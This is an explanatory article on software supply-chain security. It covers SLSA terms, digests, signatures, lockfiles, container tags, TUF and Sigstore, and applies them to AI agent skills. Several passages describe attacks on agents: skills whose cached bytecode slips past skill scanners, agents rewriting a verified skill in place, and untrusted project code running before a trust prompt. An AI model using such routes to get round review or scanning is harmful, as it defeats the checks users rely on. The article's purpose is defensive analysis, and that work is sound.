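# Software supply-chain security and the assumption that what was reviewed is what runs

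## How software and agent skills get from author to user

A software supply chain is everything that goes into producing a program and delivering it to its users: the code its authors wrote, the libraries they took from other people, the tools that turned the code into a working program and the services that distribute it. Software supply-chain security is the branch of computer security that protects this chain. Attackers target it because a change to one popular library or build tool reaches everyone who depends on it, and because most of those users never read the code. Users rely on someone else having read it, perhaps a maintainer or a company's security team, and assume that what that person read is effectively the same as what now runs on their own machines.

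*Build*, the terminology page of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework, gives fairly exact definitions of many terms that programmers use loosely. An artifact is a file or bundle of files that people distribute and use as a unit. SLSA treats artifacts as immutable, so an edited file is a new artifact. It models a supply chain as a graph, in which an artifact's chain includes the whole chain of every component that went into it.

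The rest of the discussion uses one small example. Suppose a programmer writes a formatter, a program that tidies the indentation and line breaks in code without changing what the code does. It has about 300 lines and uses one outside library to parse the code. The programmer offers it in four forms. The source package is an archive of the human-readable files. The compiled binary is a single file of machine instructions for one kind of processor. The container image bundles that binary with the system files it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. The agent skill is a folder containing written instructions for an AI agent to follow when a user wants code tidied, along with a script that does the same formatting.

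### Writing and building

Source is material that people wrote or reviewed directly, without any processing in between. SLSA traces the supply chain back to source and no further. For the formatter, the source is a commit, a recorded state of all the files in the project's repository. A co-maintainer can review it before accepting a change, and anyone can review it if the repository is public. Reviewers see variable names, comments, the exact lines that changed and usually the author's reason for changing them. Nobody later in the chain gets a better view. A reviewer of the skill sees the same kind of information, along with a page of English text.

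A build is the process that turns source and other inputs into the artifact that users receive. To make the binary, a compiler translates the 300 lines into machine instructions and a linker joins them to the parsing library. That library is a dependency, a package from elsewhere that the formatter needs, and it probably has dependencies of its own which the formatter's author has never opened. SLSA counts only inputs to the build as dependencies. The CPAN Security Group's *Glossary of Terms*, written for the Perl language's package archive, casts the net wider and includes components that a system finds only at deployment or while the program runs. (A software bill of materials is a list of such components.)

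Whoever operates the build can review the build script, the log and the versions of the tools. Many projects build on a hosted platform, which starts a fresh environment for each job and runs the steps that the author specified. Those steps may download further dependencies. The resulting binary lacks the source code's comments and most of its names. A specialist can analyze it with a disassembler, but the work is slow, and few users of a formatter will have it done.

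Under SLSA's definitions, even a source package has gone through a build. A ZIP file of source code counts as a package, not as source, because it was made from something else, such as a commit. The model allows for a build that changes nothing. The distinction matters because an archive can contain a file that the repository lacks, and someone who read only the repository would miss it.

The container image is built from layers, each a set of files. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI Image Specification* uses a Java application as an example. The image refers to the application's system libraries and dependencies as layers, and a configuration file specifies how to start the program's process. (OCI is the Open Container Initiative, which maintains the common format for images.) A reviewer can list every file in the formatter's image, but most of them will have come from a base image that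 other people built, and the formatter itself is still the same opaque binary.

An agent skill normally has no build step, so the user gets the same readable folder that the author wrote. In this respect, a skill is easier to review than a binary.

### Publishing and installing

A registry is a service that maps package names to artifacts. Examples are npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python, and Docker Hub for container images. A package manager is the program on the user's side that looks up a name in the registry, downloads the artifact and its dependencies, and installs them.

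In SLSA's terms, a registry resolves a mutable name into an immutable artifact, and publishing a release changes which artifact the name resolves to. People place their trust in the name, so two people who run the same command to install a code formatter, one in March and one in June, may receive different bytes. That is usually what they want, since the June version has fewer bugs. SLSA also defines the registry broadly, as whoever can change which artifacts users accept under a name. If users accept anything signed with a certain cryptographic key, then access to that key is, for security purposes, the registry.

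At this step the registry's operator can review the upload. The operator sees the archive as it arrived but not the discussion of the code in its repository. At large registries, automatic scanners do most of the reviewing.

A cryptographic hash and a signature connect what the author releases to what the user receives. In the image specification, as OCI Playground reproduces it, the user finds an image by name, downloads it, verifies it by hash, trusts it through a signature and then unpacks it.

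A cryptographic hash function computes a short, fixed-length fingerprint, called a digest, from a file of any length. Container images usually use SHA-256, and Chainguard's *What is the Open Container Initiative?* explains that the resulting digest serves as the image's unique identifier. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. If H is the function and d is the digest the user expects, the user checks a downloaded file x by testing whether H(x) = d. Changing a single comma in x produces an unrelated digest. By trial and error, an attacker would need on the order of 2^256 attempts to find a different file that matches a given digest, and about 2^128 to find any two different files with the same digest. Neither is feasible, so in practice equal digests mean equal files. However, an attacker who can replace both the file and the digest published beside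 it will pass the check.

A digital signature solves part of that problem. The author creates it by combining the digest with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that the signer had read them or was the author rather than someone who stole the key.

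The user is the last person who could review the formatter before it runs. A user who gets the source package can open its files, although some package managers run a package's setup code during installation, before the user has opened anything. A user who gets the binary has a file size, a digest and perhaps a signature, and one who gets the image has a list of layers.

Installing a skill mostly means copying a folder. Zed, which makes a code editor, describes skills.sh as a community registry of open-source skills. Its editor can also create a skill from the URL of a text file on GitHub. On the programming platform Replit, an installed skill sits in the project's .agents/skills folder and persists between chats, according to *Use Agent Skills*. A skill stored inside a project is copied along with it, so a user who downloads a stranger's project may receive a skill without choosing to install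 it. Agent Skills, the project behind the format, therefore suggests in its implementation guide for agent developers that such skills be loaded only after the user has marked the folder as trusted.

Some companies have a person review skills before distributing them. *Agent Skills*, an October 2026 post by Jones, describes this practice at the firm Brainlabs, where employees in any job can submit a skill for review before it goes out to everyone's agents.

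### Running

When a user starts the formatter from the source package, the machine either interprets the files directly or runs what it compiled from them. For a binary, the operating system loads the file into memory, often with shared libraries already on the machine. For a container image, the runtime unpacks the layers and starts the process that the configuration file describes. Almost nobody reads code at this point. Monitoring software can record which files the program opened and which network addresses it contacted. Unlike a code review, each record covers only one run on one set of inputs. In all of these cases the processor carries out its instructions by fixed rules, so a reviewer who knew the bytes, the input and the surrounding system could in principle work out what would happen.

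An agent runs the skill. An agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and use the network. The model itself is a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text, and without tools it can only write. The connecting software, called the harness, sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model's output may be a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness then runs the command, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is finished. Claude Code, one of the products in Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, works this way when it reads a programmer's code, edits files and runs commands. The text the model receives in each call is its context. Context has a limited size, which developers measure in tokens, or fragments of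 words.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found that its agent handled general work well but lacked the procedures that particular jobs require, so it launched skills in October 2025. A note on Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) dates the open standard to 18 December of that year. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), published on 22 October 2026, reports that more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, and that the standard was moving to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. It also reports a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones attributes both figures to skills.sh alone, so they exclude skills that companies keep in private libraries.

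### What is in a skill, and how an agent loads it

Agent Skills' *Specification* is short. A skill is a directory that contains a file with the name SKILL.md. The file opens with a header that must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. Optional header fields cover the licence, the environment the skill needs, arbitrary extra data and, experimentally, a list of tools that the skill may use without further approval. Below the header come the instructions, in whatever form the author likes. Scripts, reference documents and templates can sit alongside, by convention in folders of their own. The formatter skill might look like this:

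```
format-code/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/format.py
└── references/exceptions.md
```

with a SKILL.md that reads:

```
---
name: format-code
description: Tidies indentation and line breaks in source files.
  Use when the user asks to format or clean up code.
---
Run scripts/format.py on each file the user names.
Skip files that look machine-generated. If you are unsure,
read references/exceptions.md.
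Summarise the changes for the user when you have finished.
```

The project supplies a validation tool that checks whether the header is well formed and follows the naming rules, but does not assess the instructions or the script. According to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), the specification had no version number at the time of the handover. Versioned releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills were planned next.

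An agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the harness places only the name and description of each installed skill in the model's context, which takes roughly 100 tokens per skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the body of SKILL.md, which authors should keep below 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only if the task requires them. A user can also call a skill by name. Otherwise, according to the Agent Skills guide, most products let the model judge whether a skill matches the request and do not search for keywords. So if a user types "this file is a mess, can you sort it out?", whether the agent uses the formatter skill depends on how the model interprets the request.

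Anthropic gives the real example of a skill for PDF documents. The context starts with the user's message and the short skill descriptions. Claude uses a command to read the skill's SKILL.md, then chooses to open a second file, forms.md, because the task involves filling in a form. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the fields from a PDF, and Claude can run it without loading the script's text into context. An agent can therefore run code from a skill without the model ever having read that code. In the formatter example, format.py may run when the model has read only the one line about it in SKILL.md.

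The guide leaves several choices to each product that affect what text the model receives. Some harnesses pass the whole SKILL.md file to the model, while most of those with a dedicated tool for loading skills remove the header first. A harness may keep a copy of the instructions from the start of the session, or it may reread the file at each use and pick up any edits made in between. If two skills share a name, the one in the current project usually overrides the one in the user's home folder. These are mostly sensible engineering choices, but they mean that a person who has read one copy of format-code/SKILL.md can't be sure which text a given agent will follow.

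While the skill runs, the user is the person best placed to review it. Many agents ask for permission before they run a command, so the user sees the command. The user may well not see which reference files the model consulted, since the guide advises developers to exempt skill folders from permission prompts for reading. The model can also differ from one run to the next. Jones reports that engineers at the payments company Block share hundreds of skills and use them with their preferred agent, whether Goose, Codex, Claude or Amp.

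Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly, starting by reading every bundled file. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model*, a security vendor's post that also uses a code formatter as its example, compares a skill to a third-party library and recommends reviewing it as carefully as any open-source package. Both recommendations rely on someone reading the skill before it runs. Suppose a careful colleague reads the formatter in its repository on Monday and approves it. On Friday, someone else requests it by name and runs the copy they get. In between, there may have been a build, a new release of the parsing library and a download from a registry. If the formatter is a skill, a model has also had to decide which files "look machine-generated". What must be true for Monday's approval to be evidence about what runs on Friday?

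## The assumption stated exactly

Monday's approval protects the person who runs the formatter on Friday only by way of an argument, which people mostly leave unstated. SLSA comes close to stating it. Its introduction warns that a weak point anywhere in the chain undermines confidence in "whether the code that you run is actually the code that you scanned". The framework's aim is that a review of the source should still apply to the binary. That phrase packs together several requirements which fail in different ways. Written out, the argument looks like this:

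1. The reviewed artifact, meaning exactly the content that the colleague examined before approving it, is acceptable.
2. *Same bytes.* The bytes delivered to the user are the bytes that the colleague approved.
3. *Derivation.* If what runs came out of a compiler or packaging tool, that tool produced it faithfully from what the colleague reviewed.
4. *Closure.* Nothing outside the reviewed artifact supplies further code or instructions when it runs.
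5. *Shared reading.* The machine or agent acts on the artifact as the colleague understood it.

Therefore the executed artifact, the content that the machine or agent actually selects and acts on, is acceptable.

"Acceptable" means acceptable by the colleague's standard, on the inputs and machines the colleague had in mind. That standard can require more than the absence of malice. Taneja and Weber (2026) point out in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that an organisation may forbid an action that nobody would call malicious. The argument works for any standard that the reviewer and the user share.

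When the source has to be built, the same-bytes condition applies before and after the build. A colleague who read the formatter's source approved text files, but the user receives a binary, whose bytes differ by design. The build must start from the approved commit, and the user must receive the file that the build produced. Derivation covers the build itself.

If all five premises are true, so is the conclusion, though the conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a user who installs an unreviewed June release that only fixes bugs is running acceptable software, and is perhaps better off than someone on the reviewed March release. But when a premise is false, as it is here, the review gives the user no reason to think the software is acceptable. Whether any harm follows depends on what replaced the reviewed content.

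### What happens when one condition fails

In each of the following cases one condition fails and the other three hold.

The installed package must contain the same bytes as the reviewed one. The colleague reads version 1.4 of the source package, including its copy of the parsing library. On Wednesday someone with a stolen registry password publishes version 1.5, which also uploads every file it formats. On Friday the user installs the formatter by name and gets 1.5. The interpreter starts from the readable source files, so no compiler is involved, and the new lines need no code from elsewhere. Any programmer who opened version 1.5 would see the upload, but nobody at the user's company has opened it.

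*Derivation.* This time the build starts from the approved commit and the user downloads exactly the file that the build service produced, but one of the build tools was malicious. SLSA gives the example of an attacker who alters tar, a standard program for packing files into an archive, so that it inserts a backdoor (hidden code that lets the attacker in later) into every executable it packs. Comparing the download with the build's output doesn't reveal the backdoor, because it was already there when the service computed the digest. Rereading the 300 lines doesn't reveal it either.

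*Closure.* Suppose instead that the formatter loads the parsing library from the user's machine. The colleague reviews the line that loads it and correctly finds nothing malicious. On Thursday an attacker publishes a malicious release of the library, and on Friday the package manager installs that release alongside the formatter. The formatter itself is still byte for byte what the colleague approved. SLSA excludes this case from its threat model and treats a library loaded at run time as a separate artifact with its own threats. That division is sensible because the library should be reviewed too, but the user runs both together, and the library can read the same files as the formatter. A skill can fail the same way if SKILL.md sends the agent to a web page for the current style rules, because whoever controls the page can change the instructions at any time.

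Almost no program satisfies the closure condition if it is taken literally. Even a formatter with no libraries depends on an operating system that the colleague never read. In practice, people exempt what they already trust, such as the operating system and the language's interpreter, and apply the condition to everything else. Two careful reviewers could exempt different things, so an approval is more useful if it lists what the reviewer exempted.

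*Shared reading.* The user's agent has an exact copy of the approved skill, including the instruction to skip files that "look machine-generated". The colleague pictured compressed JavaScript with thousands of characters on a line. On Friday the agent finds a database script that another tool generated and will later check against its digest. The script has comments and sensible variable names, so the model does not class it as machine-generated and runs the formatter on it. This changes the digest, and the next deployment fails. No attacker was involved, and the colleague's reading was reasonable.

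Ordinary code can fail in this way too. A reviewer who learned Python 2 expects 7 / 2 to give 3, while Python 3 gives 3.5. But the reviewer can look up the correct answer in the language's documentation. Taneja and Weber describe the corresponding problem for skill scanners. The scanner analyses a document that is only "an imperfect bound on what runs". The agent may execute commands that the document doesn't contain, in which case a clean scan is weak evidence about them.

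### Executable-provenance soundness

A formal version of part of this argument comes from Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *PyCache Trap*. They study skills that contain Python code. Python translates source into bytecode, an intermediate form that the interpreter runs, and often saves the result in a cache file so that it can skip the translation next time. A skill can arrive with a cache file already inside, and Python may load that file without compiling the source next to it. Python's own checks determine whether it will accept the cache. They don't establish that the cache came from that source, so a scanner that reads only the source can approve one program while the machine runs another. (The seven scanners in the study passed nearly all of the skills that exploited this gap.)

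The definition says that a scanner D is *executable-provenance sound* on a package S, a task u and a configuration ρ if

```
D(V_scan(S)) = ACCEPT   ⟹   E_ρ(S, u) ∈ Recon(V_scan(S))
```

To see it at work on the formatter skill, suppose that format.py keeps its indentation rules in a second file, rules.py, which it imports.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the formatter skill |
|---|---|---|
| S | The whole package: documentation, source, scripts and anything else in it | The format-code folder, including any cache files |
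| V_scan(S) | The scanner's view, the parts of S that it inspects | SKILL.md, exceptions.md, format.py and rules.py |
| D | The scanner, as a function from a view to a decision | A program that reads those four files and accepts or rejects the skill |
| u | The task the user gives the agent | "Tidy this file" |
| ρ | The runtime configuration: the interpreter's version, where it looks for modules, when it accepts a cache | Python 3.11 with its usual settings |
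| E_ρ(S, u) | The executable that the machine selects for that task under that configuration | Bytecode for the rules module, either fresh from the compiler or from a cache |
| Recon(V_scan(S)) | The set of executables that the scanner can derive from its view | The bytecode that rules.py compiles to |

The arrow means "implies", so whenever the scanner accepts the package, the executable that runs must be one the scanner could have reconstructed from what it saw. Liao and colleagues define the *inspection–execution gap* as the set of combinations of package, task and configuration for which this fails. Because soundness depends on the whole combination, the same folder can fall in the gap on one laptop but not on another, where a different version of Python ignores the incompatible cache and compiles rules.py.

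Soundness under this definition does not depend on whether a skill is harmful. A scanner that reads openly malicious source and accepts it is sound, provided the machine then runs that same source. A scanner that rejects every skill is also sound, since an implication with a false left-hand side is true. The set Recon also needs a restriction that the formula leaves implicit. If the scanner's view includes the cache file, the scanner could "derive" the cache by copying it, and the test would pass without anyone having compared the cache with rules.py. Liao and colleagues avoid this in their validation method by compiling the source themselves and comparing the result with the cache.

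Of the four conditions, the definition best captures derivation. It assumes the same-bytes condition, because the same S appears on both sides of the arrow. If the registry replaces the package between the scan and the installation, the formula no longer describes the package the user has.

It covers closure only in part, because it concerns the executable that the machine selects for a task and doesn't specify what that executable loads next. Liao and colleagues address this with a separate requirement, *provenance closure*, whose main clause is R_ρ(U, S) ⊆ V_trusted(S). U is a set of tasks, R_ρ(U, S) is every artifact that those tasks can reach, and V_trusted(S) is everything that the validator has either checked directly or reproduced from something it checked. This closure condition applies to files that a validator can find in advance, so it doesn't cover a web page that changes next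 week.

The definition leaves out shared reading. If a skill consists only of English instructions, the scanner has read the same text that the agent acts on, so the test passes whatever the agent then does. The notation also fits an agent rather badly. Writing E_ρ(S, u) as a function implies that the package, task and configuration determine which executable runs. In an agent, the model chooses, and it may run format.py today and tidy the file with a command of its own tomorrow. Including the model and its random choices in ρ would repair the formula, but the scanner would then have to be sound for every choice the model might make.

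### From time of check to time of use

Operating-system security has long dealt with a much shorter version of the gap between Monday and Friday. Suppose a program with administrator's rights has to write to a file for an ordinary user. It checks that the user may write to the file at a given path, then opens the path. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file, which the program then overwrites. The check was correct when the program made it, but by the time the program opened the path, it led to a different file. This is called a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) flaw.

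Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, explain the Unix case by noting that a path is not a stable reference to a file, and then give a general condition for agents that operate web browsers. Such an agent captures the state of a page, spends some seconds working out what to click, and then clicks. On the Forbes home page an advertisement can appear in the meantime and take the click. Let s_c be the state of the page at the time of the check and s_u its state at the time of use, and let Bind(a, s) be whatever an action a refers to in state s. The flaw occurs when

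```
s_c ≠ s_u   and   Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)
```

For packages, let a be the command to install the formatter and let s be the state of the registry. On Monday a refers to version 1.4, and on Friday it refers to 1.5. The first half of the condition follows from the second, since one action cannot refer to two different things in one state. Changes to the registry during the week, which are inevitable in a large one, therefore matter only if they change what this name refers to.

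Jiang and colleagues describe two kinds of repair in operating systems. A program can get a handle to the file itself early on and use it for every later step, or it can combine the check and the use in a single operation so nothing can happen in between. The second is hardly practical when the check is a person spending an afternoon reading code. The first corresponds directly to *pinning*, which means naming a dependency by one exact version or digest so that a later release cannot replace it.

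The passage of time mainly threatens the same-bytes and closure conditions, since registries, libraries and web pages all change after a review. It can also threaten derivation. In one example in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, two builds share a machine, and the malicious one swaps the other's source files just before compilation, so the build record still names the harmless source. A compiler that was malicious all along can break derivation without such timing. Shared reading can fail without any delay, because a reviewer and a model may interpret the same sentence differently, but delay can add to the risk. If the vendor updates the model on Wednesday, the new version may interpret the text differently from the one the colleague tested on Monday, even if the skill's bytes are pinned.

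For skills, the agent itself may change the file. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a skill stay unchanged for the rest of the session after the agent loads it. Otherwise, an agent could rewrite a verified skill in place, and the new text would silently count as verified. Under the proposal, a person must approve any modification, and the modified skill counts as a new artifact that needs verification before the next session.

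*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers and traces much of the work in them to four root causes. One is authorisation that a system checks once and trusts forever, where Rashidi groups stale-state races, lingering permissions and plugins that a user approves once and for good. The grouping is useful, but one example fits it loosely. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Rashidi describes this as the same kind of race, but the code ran before the check, so nothing had to change between the two and pinning would not have helped.

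### Identity, harmlessness and competence

People often confuse the assumption with three other claims: that the author is who they say they are, that the artifact is harmless, and that the review was competent.

According to SLSA, a bare signature on an artifact conveys a single bit of information, and the signer and the verifier have to agree beforehand what that bit means. It might mean "I made this" or "this is fit for production". A user who concludes from a valid signature that someone has reviewed the code may be assuming something the signer never meant. An attestation avoids this ambiguity because it is a signed statement that makes a specific claim about the artifact, for example that a named build service made it from a named source revision. The signature on the attestation then shows only who made the statement.

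Premise 1 covers both the harmlessness of the code, which the reviewer was trying to judge, and the reviewer's competence, which is our reason to trust that judgement. Neither affects whether the judgement carries over to the code that runs. Version 1.1 of SLSA's threat list includes a change that tricks its reviewer and a reviewer who approves without looking, and states that SLSA addresses neither. The list also includes a different kind of attack on code review, in which an attacker submits a good change, gets a colleague's approval and then alters the change before it enters the repository. This attack breaks the same-bytes condition even if the reviewer was excellent, and the remedy is for the platform to cancel an approval when the content changes.

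Competence is harder to separate from shared reading, because a failure of either leaves the reviewer expecting one thing while the machine does another. One test is whether more care over the same text would have prevented the mistake. A Python programmer who overlooks the line that uploads files has done a poor review, and a second reader could catch that line. If the reviewer's screen shows something other than what the machine processes, extra attention to the screen won't help. SLSA gives a similar example, in which an image file contains a malicious message but the reviewer sees only the raw difference between two binary files. The test gives no clear answer for an instruction to a model such as "skip files that look machine-generated". More thought might have turned up the awkward case, but no rulebook specifies how a model must handle it.

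Sometimes the mistake is in deciding what needs review. SLSA describes an organisation that requires two reviewers for every change except changes to documentation, which it identifies by the .md extension. An attacker submits a malicious program as help.md and later gets someone to run it. SKILL.md has the same extension, and agents are designed to follow the instructions in it. A team that kept this rule after adopting skills would let one person rewrite its agents' instructions without anyone else reviewing the change.

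Suppose the formatter's author, whose identity is not in doubt, decides to steal from users. The author adds lines that upload their files, signs the release with the proper key and publishes it. A reviewer at the user's company sees the familiar name and valid signature, and approves the release after a glance. The user gets exactly those bytes, they run as written, and anyone who read them would have understood them. All four conditions hold and the claim about identity is true, but the claims about harmlessness and competence are false. When the conditions hold, the user runs the approved code whether or not the reviewer was right to approve it. SLSA acknowledges that its controls cannot directly mitigate a malicious producer, and that whom to trust is a judgement call.

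In the other case, a stranger anonymously posts an unsigned copy of version 1.4 of the source package on a file-sharing site. The copy is identical to what the colleague read on Monday. The review applies to it in full, because the colleague judged the bytes, regardless of who posted them or why. To check that the copy is identical, the user needs the digest that the colleague recorded on Monday, and has to get it from the colleague rather than from the stranger's page.

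## Whether the delivered bytes are the reviewed bytes

To ensure that users receive the same bytes that were reviewed, tools record the digest of the approved artifact, deliver that digest securely to the user and compare it with the digest of what arrives. They do this for whole trees of packages, so nobody has to copy 64-character digests by hand. If any of these steps is skipped, an attacker can substitute a different artifact without being detected.

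### Digests, lockfiles and pins

A digest is easy to define for a single file, but the formatter skill is a folder, so a tool first has to turn the folder into one string of bytes. Git, the version-control system that most projects use for their source, does this in layers. It hashes each file, then hashes a list of the names and digests in each folder. Finally, it hashes a commit record that contains the top folder's digest, the author, the message and the previous commit's digest. Changing a comma in exceptions.md therefore changes the digests of the references folder, the skill folder and the commit.

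Most Git repositories still compute commit digests with SHA-1, an older function whose output is 160 bits, usually written as 40 hexadecimal characters. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, using about 2^63 computations. They had to construct both files, and nobody knows a practical way to match the digest of a file that someone else has already written. The weakness would therefore mainly help a dishonest author, who could in principle prepare harmless and harmful versions with the same digest and submit the harmless one for review. Git rejects files that show signs of the known attacks, and this risk is remote compared with the failures described below.

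Most projects declare a range of versions for their dependencies, and the package manager picks one at installation. Molecule AI's documentation on agent plugins gives the example of a plugin that depends on version ^0.32.0 of a library. The caret allows npm to install 0.32.0 or any later release in the 0.32 series, including a malicious one published the day after an audit.

A lockfile removes this freedom. The package manager writes into it the exact version and the digest of every package it chose, including the dependencies of dependencies. If the formatter were a JavaScript package, the entry for its parsing library would contain something like this:

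```
"parse-lib": {
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "integrity": "sha512-Qm7v..."
}
```

Molecule AI recommends exact versions, a lockfile in the repository, and the command `npm ci` on build machines. That command installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile disagrees with the project's declared dependencies, whereas `npm install` may resolve the difference and rewrite the lockfile. Without the lockfile, exact versions would fix only the libraries that the project names itself, because those libraries specify their own dependencies as version ranges.

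Version pins and digest pins are also vulnerable to different attackers. With a pin to version 2.3.1, the client installs whatever the registry serves under that number. The npm registry doesn't let publishers reuse a version number, so a thief with the publisher's password can add 2.3.2 but can't alter 2.3.1. An attacker who controls the registry can alter 2.3.1, but a digest pin still protects the user if the client compares the digest. To defeat a digest pin, the attacker has to change the lockfile, either by getting write access to the user's project or by slipping the change past a reviewer. Getting it past a reviewer may be easier than it sounds, since a routine update can alter thousands of lines in a lockfile and few people read them.

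When a package manager creates a lockfile, it records the digest of each package the registry served that day. A matching digest shows only that the package hasn't changed since then. If the package was already malicious, the digest will still match, so reviewers should review the packages that match the lockfile rather than whatever the project's website offers.

Pinning also stops bug fixes from arriving, so many projects use a bot that proposes new pins as releases come out. The old review doesn't cover the newly pinned artifacts, and a team that accepts the proposals automatically is trusting the publisher again, with a delay of perhaps a few hours.

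### The same container image by tag and by digest

Suppose the colleague approves the image `formatter:1.4` on Monday. The part after the colon is a tag, a label that the publisher can later move to another image. On Wednesday the publisher rebuilds the image to pick up a patched system library and uploads the result under the same tag. No attacker is involved. (The digests here are invented and cut to their first four characters.)

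| | Monday's review | Friday, by tag | Friday, by digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the pull command | `formatter:1.4` | `formatter:1.4` | `formatter@sha256:3f9a…` |
| Image that tag 1.4 refers to | 3f9a… | b27c… | b27c… |
| Image that arrives | 3f9a… | b27c… | 3f9a…, or an error |

The client checks digests on both of Friday's pulls. An image's digest is the digest of its manifest, a short file that lists the digests of the configuration and of every layer, and the client compares each layer with the manifest. When the user pulls by tag, however, the client accepts the manifest the registry sends because it has no digest from Monday to compare it with. The check shows that the new image arrived undamaged, but it can't detect that the image has changed since Monday.

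When the user pulls by digest, the client hashes the manifest and compares the result with the digest in the command. In the notation of the time-of-check condition, Bind(a, s) for the first command varies with the state of the registry, while for the second it can only be the approved image or nothing. If the publisher has deleted Monday's image, the pull fails and someone has to decide what to do.

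An attacker needs control of the publisher's account or the registry to make a tag deliver different bytes. If the user's deployment file specifies a digest instead, the attacker has to alter that file or the client that checks the downloaded bytes against it.

The colleague also has to take the digest from the image they reviewed. If they spend Monday afternoon reading and only look up 1.4 in the registry that evening, the tag could by then point to a different image. This is the same problem as before, over a shorter period.

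The same tag can even refer to different images on different machines within one company. Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, by default reuses an image a machine already has under a given tag, unless the tag is "latest". If the image tagged 1.4 is rebuilt midweek, a machine that first pulled it on Monday keeps the approved image, while a machine added on Friday gets the rebuilt one.

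Pinning an image by digest can still deliver unreviewed bytes. Publishers often offer an image for several kinds of processor and list the variants in an index, which has its own digest. Someone who pins the index digest gets one variant on an Intel laptop and another on an ARM server. The digest fixes the bytes of both, but a colleague who inspected only the Intel variant has not reviewed what runs on the ARM server.

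### Code signing

Every new release needs a new digest, and someone has to deliver it. A signing key avoids this. The user obtains the publisher's public key once, and the machine accepts later releases that carry a valid signature. Windows and macOS work roughly like this for ordinary programs, and a certificate from a recognised authority ties the key to a company's name.

A signature check is more convenient than a digest pin, which accepts only one artifact. But on its own, a signature check accepts everything ever signed with that key, including version 1.4, the unreviewed 1.5, and last year's 1.2 with a known security hole. An attacker needs the private key, or control of a machine that will sign on request, to add to that set. The attackers behind Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, signed their drivers with keys belonging to two Taiwanese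 hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron. The signatures were mathematically valid, so Windows accepted them.

The reviewer's own signature is the most useful one for checking that the delivered bytes are the reviewed bytes. If the reviewer signs the digest of what they read, and the company's machines install only artifacts with that signature, an attacker needs the reviewer's key to get different bytes installed.

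### The Update Framework

Checking a publisher's signature does not protect a user from a thief who has the publisher's key, or from someone who controls the network or a registry mirror and serves old releases with valid signatures. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for software updaters, addresses both threats. Its designers assumed that some keys would eventually leak, so they divided signing among four roles.

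| Role | Contents of its signed file | Usual place for its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Offline, with several people |
| Targets | The length and digests of each artifact that users may install | Offline, or with teams to which the role delegates |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Often on a server |
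| Timestamp | The version number of the latest snapshot file | On a server that signs a fresh file every day or so |

The updater starts from a root file that came with the program. It fetches newer root files in order and accepts each one only if enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones signed it. Then it fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets files, and finally the artifact, which must match the length and digest in the targets file. For each signed file the updater checks the number of valid signatures, the version number and the expiry date.

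The version number protects against rollback. If the updater has already received version 40 of the snapshot file, it rejects version 31, even if its signatures are genuine. An attacker could also keep serving version 40 for months, so the user never learns of a security fix. Only the expiry date catches this, because the version number never goes down. The timestamp file expires soonest. A newly installed updater has no record of an earlier version, so it depends on expiry to protect against both rollback and this kind of delay.

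The required number of signatures is called a threshold. Suppose the root role needs 3 signatures from 5 keys, and a thief has a 5% chance of getting any particular key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

```
10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012
```

or about 1 in 860, against 1 in 20 for a single key. The team can also lose two keys and still sign. Independence is a generous assumption, since five maintainers with the same model of laptop may well fall for the same phishing email.

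An attacker's options depend on which keys they have. An attacker who controls only the network can hold back updates until the timestamp file expires and the updater raises an error. One who also has the timestamp key can hold them back until one of the other files expires. With the snapshot key as well, the attacker can combine old and new targets files that never belonged together. To introduce a new malicious artifact, the attacker needs either those two keys and enough targets keys, or enough root keys to replace all the others.

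How much this helps with Monday's approval depends on who holds the targets keys. If the registry's server automatically signs whatever publishers upload, the thief who published formatter 1.5 with a stolen password gets a valid entry in the targets file. If the user's company runs its own repository and the colleague holds a targets key, the file is in effect a list of approved digests.

### Sigstore

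Long-lived keys are a nuisance to guard, and many volunteer maintainers never bothered with them. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, lets them sign with an account they already have:

1. The maintainer, or an automated release job, proves its identity through a login provider such as Google or GitHub.
2. The signing tool generates a new pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore's certificate authority, which issues a certificate tying that key to the identity. The certificate lasts ten minutes.
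3. The tool signs the artifact's digest and throws the private key away.
4. The tool enters the signature and certificate in a public log.

The user's machine later checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and uses a trusted timestamp to confirm that the signing happened within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime. It must also check that the signer is the expected one, for instance the release job in the formatter's repository. Anyone with an email account can get a valid Sigstore signature, so without this check the machine would accept a signature from anyone.

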